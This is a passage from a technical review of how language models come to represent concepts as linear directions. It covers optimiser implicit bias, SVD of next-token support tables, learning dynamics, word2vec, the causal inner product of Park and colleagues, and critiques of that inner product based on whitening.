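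The premise is also weaker for real text, where few continuations are strictly impossible. Suppose that "king" follows the female context once for every 10,000 times that "queen" does, and that the ratio is reversed in the male context. The best log-odds are then 9.2 and −9.2, and the best Δ in the first example is the finite vector (4.6, −9.2). This vector lies along (0.5, −1) only because the two log-odds are equally large. For a second pair whose log-odds are 4.6 in the female context and −9.2 in the male one, the best Δ is (2.3, −9.2), which points about 13 degrees away. When the probabilities are nonzero, parallel differences again require proportional log-odds, as in the lemma of Marconato and colleagues. The zero-probability argument still holds approximately for words that a context almost rules out.

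Weight decay also changes the limit. Developers often shrink all parameters slightly at each step, which for plain gradient descent amounts to adding a penalty on squared length to the loss. Soudry and colleagues note that a penalty that doesn't vanish generally leads away from the max-margin solution. The difference vectors still become parallel, at least in the problem of Theorem 4. All pairs have the same loss, and with a penalty that loss has exactly one minimum, so all the difference vectors converge to the same finite vector. In the example, a penalty of 0.005|Δ|² gives roughly (2.2, −3.4) for every pair, which is not the max-margin direction. The leftover components of 3 and −3 from the table, which gradient descent never removes without a penalty, decay to zero.

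Weight decay also helps embeddings and unembeddings match. Adding λ(|u|² + |v|²)/2 to the loss of Theorem 12, with λ between 0 and 1, makes each step multiply u + v by 1 + ηL − ηλ and u − v by 1 − ηL − ηλ. With small steps, the sum settles at the length where L equals λ, and the difference then shrinks by a constant factor each step. The two vectors become equal at a finite length, exponentially fast instead of logarithmically. A modest amount of weight decay therefore supports the conclusion of Jiang and colleagues better than their own infinite-time argument does, although this calculation still assumes the simplified loss and the lookup table.

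### Adam has a different bias

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each coordinate's step by a running measure of the size of that coordinate's gradients. Soudry and colleagues noted that this rescaling changes the implicit bias. Researchers later found that, under certain learning-rate schedules, Adam maximises a margin in which a vector's size is measured by its largest coordinate (the max-norm) instead of its Euclidean length.

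The proof of Theorem 4 relies on the Euclidean problem always having a single solution, but the max-norm problem may have many. In the example, Δ = (a, b) must satisfy a ≥ 0.5 and b ≤ −1, so its max norm is at least 1. Every vector from (0.5, −1) to (1, −1) achieves this minimum, so two difference vectors could both be optimal and still be 18 degrees apart. A proof for Adam would have to show that the algorithm picks the same solution for every pair, which a theorem about the margin alone cannot show.

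Adam also has a small stability constant ε in its denominator, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes when every step uses the full dataset. If the step size falls in proportion to 1/√t, the updates come to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps of order (ln(1/ε))², but the classifier at that point still nearly maximises the max-norm margin. Reaching a fixed Euclidean margin larger than max-norm solutions offer takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. If the step size instead falls in proportion to 1/t, the number of steps is exponential in such a power. A training run of ordinary length may therefore never come near the Euclidean limit.

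Batch size also affects which direction Adam converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction, unlike full-batch Adam. On other datasets, per-sample Adam maximises a margin that depends on the data.

When several layers train together, the bias can depend on the run. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study models in which multiplying all parameters by a number z multiplies the output by a power of z. The power is 2 for the dot product f(x)·g(y) with freely adjustable vectors, and equals the depth for networks without bias terms. For deep linear networks with a power above 2, trained at a constant learning rate, they prove that no single squared norm describes the margin that Adam maximises across all runs. In each run, Adam maximises a weighted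 Euclidean margin whose weights depend on the path of that run, and the final direction depends on the starting point. At a power of exactly 2, a constant learning rate is just inside the range where they prove a max-norm bias, provided the gradients settle into a fixed direction with no zero coordinates.

Each word pair has its own unembeddings, and the paths of these vectors may give them different weights, so two pairs could have the same data points and still end up with different directions. Weight decay does not restore the Euclidean picture either. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that AdamW (Adam with weight decay) tends towards solutions that minimise the loss under a limit on the largest parameter. None of these theorems rules out parallel differences, and Jiang and colleagues obtained nearly parallel ones when they repeated their simulations with Adam, but the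 proof of Theorem 4 covers only gradient descent.

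## Which directions are learned when the whole prediction problem is solved

Theorems 4 and 5 of Jiang and colleagues cover only two contexts at a time, but real training has to fit all of them at once. Several papers therefore keep the full set of contexts and tokens and simplify the network instead, either by treating every embedding as a free vector or by making every layer linear.

### A table of possible continuations

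Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, list every distinct context in the training text and record which tokens ever follow it. This gives a support table of ones and zeros, with a row for each token and a column for each context. They then choose free vectors f(x) and g(y) to minimise

cross-entropy + (λ/2)(sum of |f(x)|² over contexts + sum of |g(y)|² over tokens),

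and ask what the solution approaches as the penalty λ shrinks to zero.

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any table of scores f(x)·g(y) as a sum of simple patterns:

score(y, x) = σ1 u1(y) v1(x) + σ2 u2(y) v2(x) + …

Each list uk has one entry per token, and each vk has one per context. Every list is a unit vector, the uk are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vk. The singular values σk are positive and run from largest to smallest. The shortest vectors that produce a given score table have coordinates √σk uk(y) for token y and √σk vk(x) for context x, and their penalty is λ times the sum of the singular values. The only remaining freedom is to rotate all the vectors together, so the penalty rules out shears like the one that changed the angles in the toy model.

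If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, the scores split into two parts as λ goes to zero. One part stays finite and matches the log-odds between tokens that follow a context. The other grows without limit in a direction that solves a margin problem. In each context, the tokens that can follow must have equal scores, at least 1 above the score of every token that never follows. Among the score tables that meet this condition, the solution has the smallest sum of singular values, which favours tables with few singular directions.

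The margin problem does not depend on how often each token occurs, so two contexts that allow the same tokens end up with embeddings in the same direction, even if the token frequencies differ.

Subtracting each column's mean from the support table always gives a table that meets the constraints of the margin problem. If we then set all the singular values of this centred table to 1, and every entry for an impossible token in the resulting table is negative, the centred table also solves the problem. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues conjecture that it is close to the solution in other cases.

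### Three contexts and four tokens

Here is an invented support table, with the centred values in brackets.

| Token | "She was a" | "He was a" | "The throne passed to the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0 (−½) | 1 (½) | 1 (½) |
| queen | 1 (½) | 0 (−½) | 1 (½) |
| man | 0 (−½) | 1 (½) | 0 (−½) |
| woman | 1 (½) | 0 (−½) | 0 (−½) |

The centred table has two singular directions. The first is gender, with σ1 = √2, u1 = (−½, ½, −½, ½) and v1 = (0.71, −0.71, 0). The second is royalty, with σ2 = 1, u2 = (½, ½, −½, −½) and v2 = (0, 0, 1). The table passes the check, so it is the exact solution. The token vectors point along (−0.59, 0.5) for "king", (0.59, 0.5) for "queen", (−0.59, −0.5) for "man" and (0.59, −0.5) for "woman". Subtracting "king" from "queen" or "man" from "woman" gives the same gender difference, (1.19, 0). Subtracting "man" from "king" or "woman" from "queen" gives the same royalty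 difference, (0, 1). If the throne passes to a queen 30% of the time, the finite part of the scores keeps the log-odds of "queen" against "king" at −0.85 in that context while the other part grows.

If the throne context is replaced with "The beekeeper saw that the hive had lost its", which only "queen" can follow, the centred table still passes the check, but the gender differences are now 51 degrees apart (cosine 0.63). When the centred table is the solution, the gender differences can share a direction only if every context that allows "queen" but not "king" also allows "woman" but not "man", and vice versa. The hive context breaks this condition, and so does any context that fixes both gender and royalty, because it allows only one of the four words.

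The latent conditional model contains many contexts of that kind. With two concepts, it has four contexts that fix one concept, four that fix both and one that fixes neither. The centred table for these nine contexts also passes the check. Gender and royalty each have a singular value of √3, and a third direction, which contrasts "queen" and "man" with "king" and "woman", has a singular value of 1. This third direction is the product of gender and royalty, and it pushes the two gender differences apart:

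cosine = (√3 − 1) / (√3 + 1) = 0.27.

If the text contains four different contexts for each combination of both concepts, but still only one context of every other kind, the cosine falls to 0.10. So the directions learned by solving the whole problem can be much less aligned than the two-context theorems predict.

Limiting the number of dimensions may restore parallel differences. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) suggest that a model with d dimensions learns the d largest singular directions, and the results of a small synthetic experiment with squared error were consistent with this. If so, a two-dimensional model of the nine contexts would drop the product direction, and the gender differences would be exactly parallel. In the complete model with seven concepts, the seven largest singular values of the centred table belong to the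 seven single concepts. This may partly explain why Jiang and colleagues found nearly parallel differences in seven dimensions.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues tested their predictions on a four-layer transformer with 128 dimensions. The training text came from simple children's stories and had 104 distinct words and about 400 distinct contexts. They trained the model until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value, and the similarities between the learned vectors closely resembled the predicted ones. For example, the embeddings of the contexts "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" nearly aligned, since similar words can follow both.

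Large language models are far from these conditions. They typically have fewer dimensions than tokens, and they don't reach the lowest possible loss on their training text. Extending the result from a vanishing penalty to gradient descent is also a heuristic, because the two have been proven equivalent only for certain convex problems, and this problem is not convex.

### Broad contrasts come first

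The size of a singular value also affects when a model learns the direction. Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace cross-entropy with squared error, so that training fits the scores directly to the centred support table. If the vectors start small and already aligned with the singular directions, the strength of direction k grows from a starting value s0 according to

sk(t) = σk / (1 + (σk/s0 − 1) exp(−2σk t)).

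The strength stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to σk. For very small s0, the time of the rise is proportional to 1/σk.

This formula comes from earlier work on linear networks. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used it to explain why a network separates animals from plants before birds from fish. The animal–plant contrast accounts for more of the data, so the network learns it first. Learning happens in stages only with at least two trained layers, since a single-layer network learns all the contrasts at essentially the same time. Free embeddings count as two layers because training adjusts both f and g.

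Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same order in a two-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is". The model learned the broad classes of animals and plants by epoch 20 and finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. They have no proof of this order for cross-entropy, under which the singular directions interact as they grow.

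In the example with nine contexts, the model learns gender and royalty (√3) before their product (1). With s0 = 10⁻⁷, the cosine between the two gender differences starts at 0, reaches 0.62 at time 1 and exceeds 0.99 at time 5. It then drops to 0.57 at time 8 and 0.27 at time 12 as the model learns the product direction. A researcher who examined this model at time 5 would conclude that it has an almost perfect gender direction.

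### The dynamics of abstraction

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve for this trajectory in a more general setting. Each item has two binary concepts, shape and colour. A linear layer maps the item's input vector to a hidden vector, and a second linear layer, the readout, maps the hidden vector to a target. Training minimises squared error, and the readout is always the best one for the current hidden vectors. They define the "abstraction" α of shape as the cosine between the square–circle difference among red items and the same difference among blue items.

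The inputs, targets and hidden vectors each have a shape part, a colour part and a product part, which depends on the combination of the two. A symmetry assumption keeps these parts perpendicular. Let ν be the squared strength of the product part divided by that of the shape part. Then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), and at the end of training

α = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy)),

where νx is the ratio for the inputs and νy the ratio for the targets.

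Shape therefore gets a perfectly linear representation if the product part is missing from either the inputs or the targets. Labels that simply state the shape and colour have no product part. The targets in next-token prediction may have one, and Yang and colleagues note that its νy may be far from negligible. The formula also reproduces the 0.27 from the nine contexts, since free vectors correspond to inputs with νx = 1, and the squared singular values, 3 and 1, give νy = 1/3.

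When νxνy is below 1 and α starts below its final value, α overshoots that value during training. The smaller the starting weights, the closer the peak is to 1 and the longer α stays near it. With small enough starting weights, α stays near 1 for longer than any fixed training run. Nearly parallel differences in a trained model might therefore be temporary, even if they last a long time.

Extra layers bring the final α closer to that of the targets. With L hidden layers whose strengths grow in step,

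arctanh α = (arctanh αx + L arctanh αy) / (L + 1),

where αx and αy are the values for the raw inputs and the targets. If αx is 0.2 and αy is 0.8, one hidden layer ends at 0.57 and six end at 0.75.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on small convolutional networks that classified images of coloured shapes. As predicted, smaller starting weights gave a higher peak, and deeper networks ended with a higher α. They also prove that, in very wide two-layer networks, certain non-linear functions, including ReLU, never increase |α|. With ReLU, perfect targets no longer guarantee α = 1, because the final value depends more on the inputs.

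To test this result on a language model, they replaced the non-linear function in one block of Gemma 4 E2B, an open model from Google, with the identity. Alignment improved for all 18 language-pair concepts they measured, such as English/Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. Linear probes generalised at least as well for 17 of the 18, and their accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average. This test supports the claim about non-linear functions, but it provides little evidence about the formula for the end of training, which assumes squared error and two symmetric concepts.

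### A close approximation of word2vec

The clearest match between such a theory and training on real text comes from word2vec. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) had already shown that the method approximately reduces to a spectral decomposition when the vectors are short. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, also solve for the course of training. They give each word one vector e(a) for both its roles, as centre and as neighbour, and keep only the terms of the loss up to the square of e(a)·e(b). With suitable weights on the word pairs, training then minimises the sum of

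(e(a)·e(b) − M(a, b))², where M(a, b) = 2 (p(a, b) − p(a)p(b)) / (p(a, b) + p(a)p(b)).

M equals 2 tanh(PMI/2), where PMI is pointwise mutual information. In the royal example from the section on word vectors, the PMI values of 0.47 and −0.92 become M values of 0.46 and −0.86. The two measures differ most for words that never occur together, for which PMI is minus infinity and M is −2.

From small starting values, the vectors pick up the eigenvectors of M one at a time. (An eigenvector plays the role of a singular direction in a symmetric table.) The squared strength of component k rises from s0 to its eigenvalue λk at around the time

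τk = (1/λk) ln(λk/s0).

A model with d dimensions stops after learning the d largest components. Stopping training early therefore has the same effect as using fewer dimensions. The result is exact if the vectors start aligned with the eigenvectors. For random initial vectors, Karkada and colleagues derive it in the limit where those vectors are very small, but they leave rigorously bounding the dropped terms to future work.

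They compared the approximation with ordinary word2vec on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, using 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The components grew at about the predicted times, even with ordinary starting values and small random batches. The final vectors also performed similarly on a standard analogy test:

| Method | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training on the approximate loss | 65.1% |
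| Direct factorisation of M | 66.3% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI, negative values set to 0 | 50.6% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% |

The poor result for PMI shows that the learned vectors depend heavily on which low-dimensional approximation training finds. A least-squares fit to PMI uses most of its capacity to fit pairs of words that rarely occur together. Levy and Goldberg's optimum is therefore a poor guide to the vectors that word2vec learns when it has few dimensions.

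### Singular directions and named concepts

Singular directions are perpendicular to each other and ordered by how much of the table each one explains, so they need not match the concepts people name. With the hive context, the second singular direction has entries of about 0.1 for "king", 0.6 for "queen", 0.1 for "man" and −0.8 for "woman". This direction matches neither gender nor royalty.

Even when a table contains clean concepts, the decomposition may not give each one its own direction. In the table of nine contexts, gender and royalty have equal singular values, so an SVD may just as well return one direction that separates "queen" from "man" and another that separates "king" from "woman". This only rotates the token vectors, so the angle between the gender differences stays the same. Whether a concept has a direction in Park and colleagues' sense depends on those differences, and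 that direction can be a mixture of several singular directions.

Results on real text are similar. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built support tables with 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from children's stories and from Wikipedia. Most single directions had no clear meaning, but combinations of signs were easier to interpret. In the stories, words with positive entries in the first two directions were verbs, and the sign of the third separated past from present tense. They found similar groups in the unembeddings of GPT-2. This evidence is informal, because they judged the groups by eye and displayed results for the numbers of directions that gave the most readable groups.

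In the word vectors that Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, the three largest components corresponded to biography, government and geography, while the hundredth had no obvious theme. Differences such as "went" minus "going" were spread over a handful of the largest components, many of them related to history or change over time, plus noise from many others. As the model gained components, the part these differences shared first stood out more clearly from the noise, then became harder to distinguish from it. Analogies often still worked at that stage, because the word vectors had also moved further apart, leaving fewer wrong answers near the right one.

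## Inner products and when unrelated concepts are orthogonal

Singular directions are perpendicular by construction, but the directions of named concepts, such as gender and royalty, need not be. A shear can change the angle between two concept directions without changing any prediction, so comparing such angles requires a choice of inner product, which the training loss does not determine.

An inner product has the form ⟨a, b⟩ = a·Mb, where M is a symmetric matrix and a·Ma is positive for every non-zero vector a. If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary (Euclidean) dot product. The cosine of the angle between a and b is ⟨a, b⟩ / √(⟨a, a⟩⟨b, b⟩), so changing M can change the angle. Park and colleagues propose choosing M according to what the concepts mean.

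### The causal inner product

Causally separable concepts are those with a word for every combination of their values, however rare some combinations are in text. A causal inner product is one under which the token directions u and u′ of any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal:

⟨u, u′⟩ = u·Mu′ = 0.

Park and colleagues impose this orthogonality as a requirement rather than deriving it from training. The requirement lets M convert token directions into context directions. Let u be the token direction of gender. Then (Mu)·u = ⟨u, u⟩ is positive, and (Mu)·u′ is zero for the token direction u′ of every concept that is causally separable from gender. The context direction v in the section on formal definitions meets the same two conditions. If there are enough causally separable concepts to form a basis, these conditions determine its direction, so v points along Mu.

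With M, one can therefore compute a steering vector without context pairs by averaging the vector differences between the words in each of a list of pairs to get u, then multiplying u by M.

### Estimating it from the vocabulary

Finding M directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts, so Park and colleagues make an assumption about the vocabulary. Let v and v′ be the context directions of two causally separable concepts, and let y be a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. They assume that v·g(y) and v′·g(y) are independent. For example, learning that a random word is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof only requires the two numbers to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

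Suppose a causal inner product exists, and that d mutually causally separable concepts have token directions u1, …, ud that form a basis, each scaled so that ⟨ui, ui⟩ = 1. Let G be the matrix with these directions as columns, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of g(y). The derivation takes three steps.

1. The directions are orthogonal and have length one under M, so GᵀMG = I. It follows that GᵀM = G⁻¹.
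2. The context directions are Mu1, …, Mud. The covariance of (Mui)·g(y) and (Muj)·g(y) is ui·MΣMuj, which is zero for i ≠ j by assumption. GᵀMΣMG is therefore a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Call it D⁻¹.
3. Substituting step 1 gives G⁻¹Σ(G⁻¹)ᵀ = D⁻¹, and inverting both sides gives GᵀΣ⁻¹G = D.

Since D is diagonal, the d directions are also orthogonal under Σ⁻¹. We can compute Σ from the unembedding matrix alone, without naming any concepts. Park and colleagues therefore use M = Σ⁻¹, which amounts to setting D to the identity.

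The sheared toy model shows the calculation, in the version where both concepts have exact directions. Its whole vocabulary is "king" at (2, 0), "queen" at (4, 2), "man" at (−1, 0) and "woman" at (1, 2). The gender difference is (2, 2) and the royalty difference is (3, 0), with a Euclidean cosine of 0.71. The mean token is (1.5, 1), and

Σ = [3.25, 1; 1, 1], so Σ⁻¹ = [0.44, −0.44; −0.44, 1.44],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying the gender difference by Σ⁻¹ gives (0, 2). This lies along (0, 1), the correct steering direction from the earlier example. The inner product of the two differences is (3, 0)·(0, 2) = 0, so gender and royalty are orthogonal again.

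The orthogonality depends on the assumption about random tokens. Suppose we add two more words for royal men, "emperor" and "duke", with the same vector as "king". Royal words are now mostly male, so gender and royalty are correlated across the vocabulary, although all four combinations still exist. The cosine between gender and royalty under the new Σ⁻¹ is 0.25, not 0. The steering vector for gender now also affects royalty. For every 4 units it adds to the log-odds of "queen" against "king", it adds 1 unit to the log-odds of "king" against "man".

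Park and colleagues draw tokens from the vocabulary rather than from running text because text may contain accidental correlations between concepts. The drawback is that an obscure word fragment counts as much as "the".

Even when the assumption holds, it does not fully determine the inner product. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d directions orthogonal fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them. The remaining d numbers are the entries of D, one weight for each concept. In the four-word vocabulary, the cosine between the step from "man" to "king" and the step from "man" to "queen" is 0.71 under Σ⁻¹. Multiplying gender's weight by four keeps gender and royalty orthogonal but lowers this cosine to 0.45. Right angles between separable concepts are therefore meaningful under a causal inner product, but cosines between individual words still depend on a conventional choice of weights.

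Σ⁻¹ does remove the ambiguity that shears create. If Ag(y) + b replaces every g(y), the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, and the new inner product of Au and Au′ is

(Au)·(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Au′) = u·Σ⁻¹u′.

All these versions of the model therefore have the same cosines, whether or not the assumption about random tokens is true. But other matrices would also keep the cosines the same across versions. One example is the inverse of the covariance computed with tokens weighted by their frequency in text.

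### Tests on LLaMA-2 and Gemma

Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, using from 4 word pairs for pronoun/possessive (such as "he" and "his") to 63 for singular/plural. Under Σ⁻¹, most of the inner products between the 351 pairs of concepts were close to zero. However, the ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did the language pairs. Capitalisation, as in "always" and "Always", overlapped with every language pair except French/Spanish. This makes sense because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while German capitalises all nouns and English only proper ones.

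| Comparison | Euclidean inner product | Σ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2: most causally separable concepts | nearly orthogonal | nearly orthogonal |
| LLaMA-2: frequent/infrequent words against separable concepts | large overlap with many | much smaller overlap |
| LLaMA-2: English/French against French/German and French/Spanish | small overlap | large overlap |
| Gemma-2B: causally separable concepts | no pattern that follows meaning | nearly orthogonal |

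Some of the overlap within groups would occur even with random vectors, because different pairs can share a word. For example, "accept"/"accepts" and "accept"/"accepted" share "accept". If the three words had orthogonal vectors of equal length, the two differences would still have a cosine of 0.5. English/French and French/German pairs can share French words in the same way. The result for capitalisation is more informative, since the capitalisation pairs need not share any words with the language pairs.

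The steering experiment used 15 contexts that "king" should follow, such as "Long live the". Adding the gender vector Σ⁻¹u raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" roughly constant. After "Long live the", adding a small multiple of the vector made "Queen" the most likely next word, and adding a larger multiple made "queen" the most likely.

This looks like independent evidence for Σ⁻¹, but at the final layer it mostly repeats the inner products. Adding cΣ⁻¹u to f(x) changes the log-odds of any word pair by c times the inner product of u with that pair's difference vector. The change is the same in every context, so the 15 contexts do not provide 15 separate tests. Park and colleagues also checked that v·g(y) and v′·g(y) are uncorrelated for gender and English/French across all 32,000 tokens. With v = Σ⁻¹u and v′ = Σ⁻¹u′, however, their covariance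 is

u·Σ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹u′ = u·Σ⁻¹u′,

which is again the inner product from the first test.

Their test on Wikipedia passages does use new data. The French/Spanish token direction separated French passages from Spanish ones, and the male/female direction did not. But this test uses u as a probe, and its output, u·f(x), does not depend on the choice of inner product. The main evidence for Σ⁻¹ in particular is therefore the pattern of which concepts are orthogonal and which overlap.

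### When the Euclidean inner product works

Park and colleagues had not expected the Euclidean inner product to work so well in LLaMA-2. They suggest that the initial values or the training algorithm may favour unembeddings that vary about equally in all directions. Σ would then be close to a multiple of the identity, and the two inner products would give nearly the same angles. For Gemma-2B, they point out that the unembeddings are also the tokens' input vectors, so the origin of the space may be meaningful.

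Jiang and colleagues offer a derivation, based on their latent conditional model. Their Theorem 7 concerns two concepts i and j, such as gender and royalty, that are separated in the graph of dependencies. Assume that every list of concept values has a positive probability. Take a list c and a context d that leaves gender unknown and is compatible with c. If the model's probabilities for the two words that differ from c at most in gender are exactly right in all such contexts, then

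g(c with i set to 1) − g(c with i set to 0) is perpendicular to f(d with j set to its value in c) − f(d with j unknown).

The paper's main text has i where the appendix has j in part of this statement, and this version follows the appendix. The statement means that the step from "king" to "queen" is perpendicular to the step from a context that doesn't specify royal or non-royal to one that specifies royal.

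The proof compares the log-odds of "queen" against "king" in the two contexts. Because the concepts form a Markov random field, p(c) is a product of factors, each involving only concepts that are all linked to one another. Factors without gender cancel from the log-odds, and the rest do not involve royalty, so the log-odds are the same in both contexts. By the log-odds identity, the token difference then has the same dot product with both context embeddings, so its dot product with the difference between those embeddings is zero.

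Corollary 8 turns this into a result about two token directions. It assumes that both concepts have matched representations, meaning that each concept has the same direction for tokens as for contexts. Let f(royal), f(not royal) and f(open) be the embeddings of three contexts that leave gender unknown and differ only in royalty.

1. Applying Theorem 7 to "king" and "queen" shows that their difference is perpendicular to f(royal) − f(open).
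2. Applying it to "man" and "woman" shows that their difference is perpendicular to f(not royal) − f(open).
3. Both token differences point along the gender direction u, so u is perpendicular to both context steps and hence to f(royal) − f(not royal).
4. Royalty has a matched representation, so this last step points along the token direction of royalty. The token directions of gender and royalty are therefore orthogonal.

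The Euclidean inner product enters the argument through the match between u and v. Theorem 7 involves only dot products between token differences and context differences, which a shear leaves unchanged. The corollary compares two token directions, and a shear can change the angle between them, so it holds only if the shear preserves the match. In Park and colleagues' terms, if u and v coincide for every concept, the identity matrix converts one into the other, and the Euclidean inner product is a causal one. The earlier arguments about gradient descent and weight decay give reasons to expect an approximate match, though only for simplified losses.

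Theorem 7 holds more generally than stated, because its proof does not need the two concepts to be separated. A token fixes every concept, so in any compatible context d, p(c|d) equals p(c) divided by the probability of the values that d fixes. That divisor is the same for "queen" and "king", so it cancels from their ratio. In the earlier example where female and royal were strongly correlated, "queen" had probability 0.4 and "king" 0.1 when nothing was fixed, and they have 0.8 and 0.2 in the royal context. The odds are 4 to 1 in both cases, although fixing royalty raises the overall probability of a feminine word from 0.5 to 0.8.

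The theorem doesn't explain why unrelated concepts in particular should be orthogonal. It implies the same for correlated concepts, provided that they have exact matched directions, which a strong enough correlation can rule out. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' own simulations, where concepts were nearly orthogonal whatever their dependencies, given enough dimensions. They suggest that this is partly due to the vectors' lengths. A concept's token and context differences must have a large dot product with each other, which tends to make both long. Dot products across concepts often have to stay small, and long vectors with a small dot product are nearly orthogonal.

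### Orthogonality where none should exist

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges the evidence for the causal inner product in the work of Park and colleagues described above and in a follow-up on hierarchies of concepts, such as mammals among animals. The critics reran the follow-up's code with different categories. In one test they used emotions and expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but the words for joy spread around zero on the sadness axis, much as if the two emotions were unrelated. In another test they made five categories out of random objects, with "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" in the same one. These categories showed the same orthogonality, as did categories built from a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

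The critics attribute this to whitening. Using Σ⁻¹ is equivalent to subtracting the mean from every token vector, multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), and taking ordinary dot products. The transformed vectors z(y) have identity covariance, so they vary equally in all directions.

The effect is easiest to see when the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. If the token vectors are linearly independent, whitening places them at equal distances from one another, and the difference vectors of any two pairs that share no token are exactly orthogonal. The critics illustrate this case with an alphabet of six letters, labeling some "bleggs" and the rest "rubes". The geometric relations in the follow-up paper also hold for these invented concepts.

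Real vocabularies are larger than the number of dimensions, d, but a similar result holds on average. For any fixed vector w, the average of (w·z(y))² over the vocabulary is |w|², because the covariance is the identity. The average squared length of z(y) is d, so if every transformed token has this squared length, the average squared cosine between w and a transformed token is exactly 1/d. With LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 1/64, or 0.016, whatever the model has learned. Without whitening, a few directions with large variance can make typical cosines much larger.

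Some pairs of concepts are still not orthogonal. In the vocabulary with "emperor" and "duke", for example, gender and royalty had a cosine of 0.25 under Σ⁻¹. But when nearly all vectors are nearly orthogonal, the near-orthogonality of two particular concepts is weak evidence that the inner product reflects their meaning. The critics argue that stronger evidence would require values clearly smaller than the random baseline. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also argues that the definition is too permissive, because it would allow an inner product under which all distinct concepts are orthogonal.

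In the emotions test, a cosine near zero would be correct if joy and sadness are two separate yes/no concepts rather than opposite ends of one. They may be separate, since a context such as "The diary was full of" can make both "joy" and "sadness" more likely than "furniture". The critics' practical complaint would remain, because subtracting a sadness vector would then do nothing to produce joy. This argument doesn't apply to the toasters and penguins example.

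The objection is also weaker against the claim that a concept has a direction at all. Park and colleagues estimated each concept's direction with one word pair left out, then measured how far the omitted pair pointed along it. Whitening gives no reason to expect the omitted pair to align with that direction. A set of random word pairs would typically fail this test, because the omitted pair would be nearly orthogonal to the average of the others.

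The length of an average also helps show whether the vectors share a component. The average of 100 random whitened vectors is typically about a tenth as long as one of them, but averaging does not shrink a component that all 100 share. One reader of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random sets formed the same shapes as the animals but lay closer to the centre.

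### Which languages overlap

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the causal inner product to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). These eight languages give 28 bilingual contrasts, such as English/French, and the paper adds three concepts unrelated to language. It uses translated word pairs in which both words are single tokens, and tests three open models: Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B.

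Most contrasts had a stable direction, though it was weaker for closely related pairs such as Dutch/Swedish. Contrasts with no language in common were mostly close to orthogonal under Σ⁻¹. Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening in many dimensions can produce this near-orthogonality by itself, so they base their argument on the exceptions, which they find among related languages. They conclude that languages are largely separable, but that a change aimed at one language may affect related languages, so a safety filter built for English might carry over to some languages better than others.

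Looking at exceptions is a reasonable answer to the whitening objection, but shared words complicate it. The 28 contrasts form 378 pairs, and 168 of those pairs have a language in common, which by itself produces overlap. Shared spelling can also produce overlap in the other 210. For example, "casa" means "house" in both Spanish and Portuguese. If it is one token, then "house"/"casa" for English/Spanish and "maison"/"casa" for French/Portuguese contain the same vector, and their cosine would be 0.5 even if all tokens were orthogonal. Related languages share more spellings, so this overlap would also increase with linguistic similarity. Marinov and colleagues mention that some overlap may come from surface features and, like Park and colleagues, report a link between German and capitalisation. Repeating the comparison without shared tokens would show how much overlap remains.

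The result on whole passages avoids the problem of whitening because it uses only u·f(x), and so concerns the model's predictions. Spanish and French Wikipedia passages differed noticeably in their position along the Italian/Portuguese direction, which means the predicted balance between Italian and Portuguese words depends on whether the passage is in French or Spanish. Steering along the language directions shifted the log-odds of individual words as expected, but gave only limited control over the text the models then wrote.

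## Simulations and measurements in trained language models

Jiang and colleagues proved theorems about gradient descent for selected parts of next-token prediction, such as two contexts that fix a single concept. To see what happens when a model learns many kinds of context together, they trained small models on artificial data from their latent conditional model.

### Random graphs and lookup tables

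Each simulation starts with a random graph of m binary concepts, with arrows from some concepts (parents) to others. For each combination of values of a concept's parents, Jiang and colleagues draw the probability that the concept equals 1 uniformly from 0.3 to 0.7. They sample lists of concept values from this graph and hide a random selection of values in each list, so that (1, 0, 1) might become (1, ⋄, 1). The masked list is the context, and the full list is the token the model must predict. Both f and g are lookup tables of m-dimensional vectors. Training minimises the cross-entropy by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computing each step from a small random batch of 100 lists.

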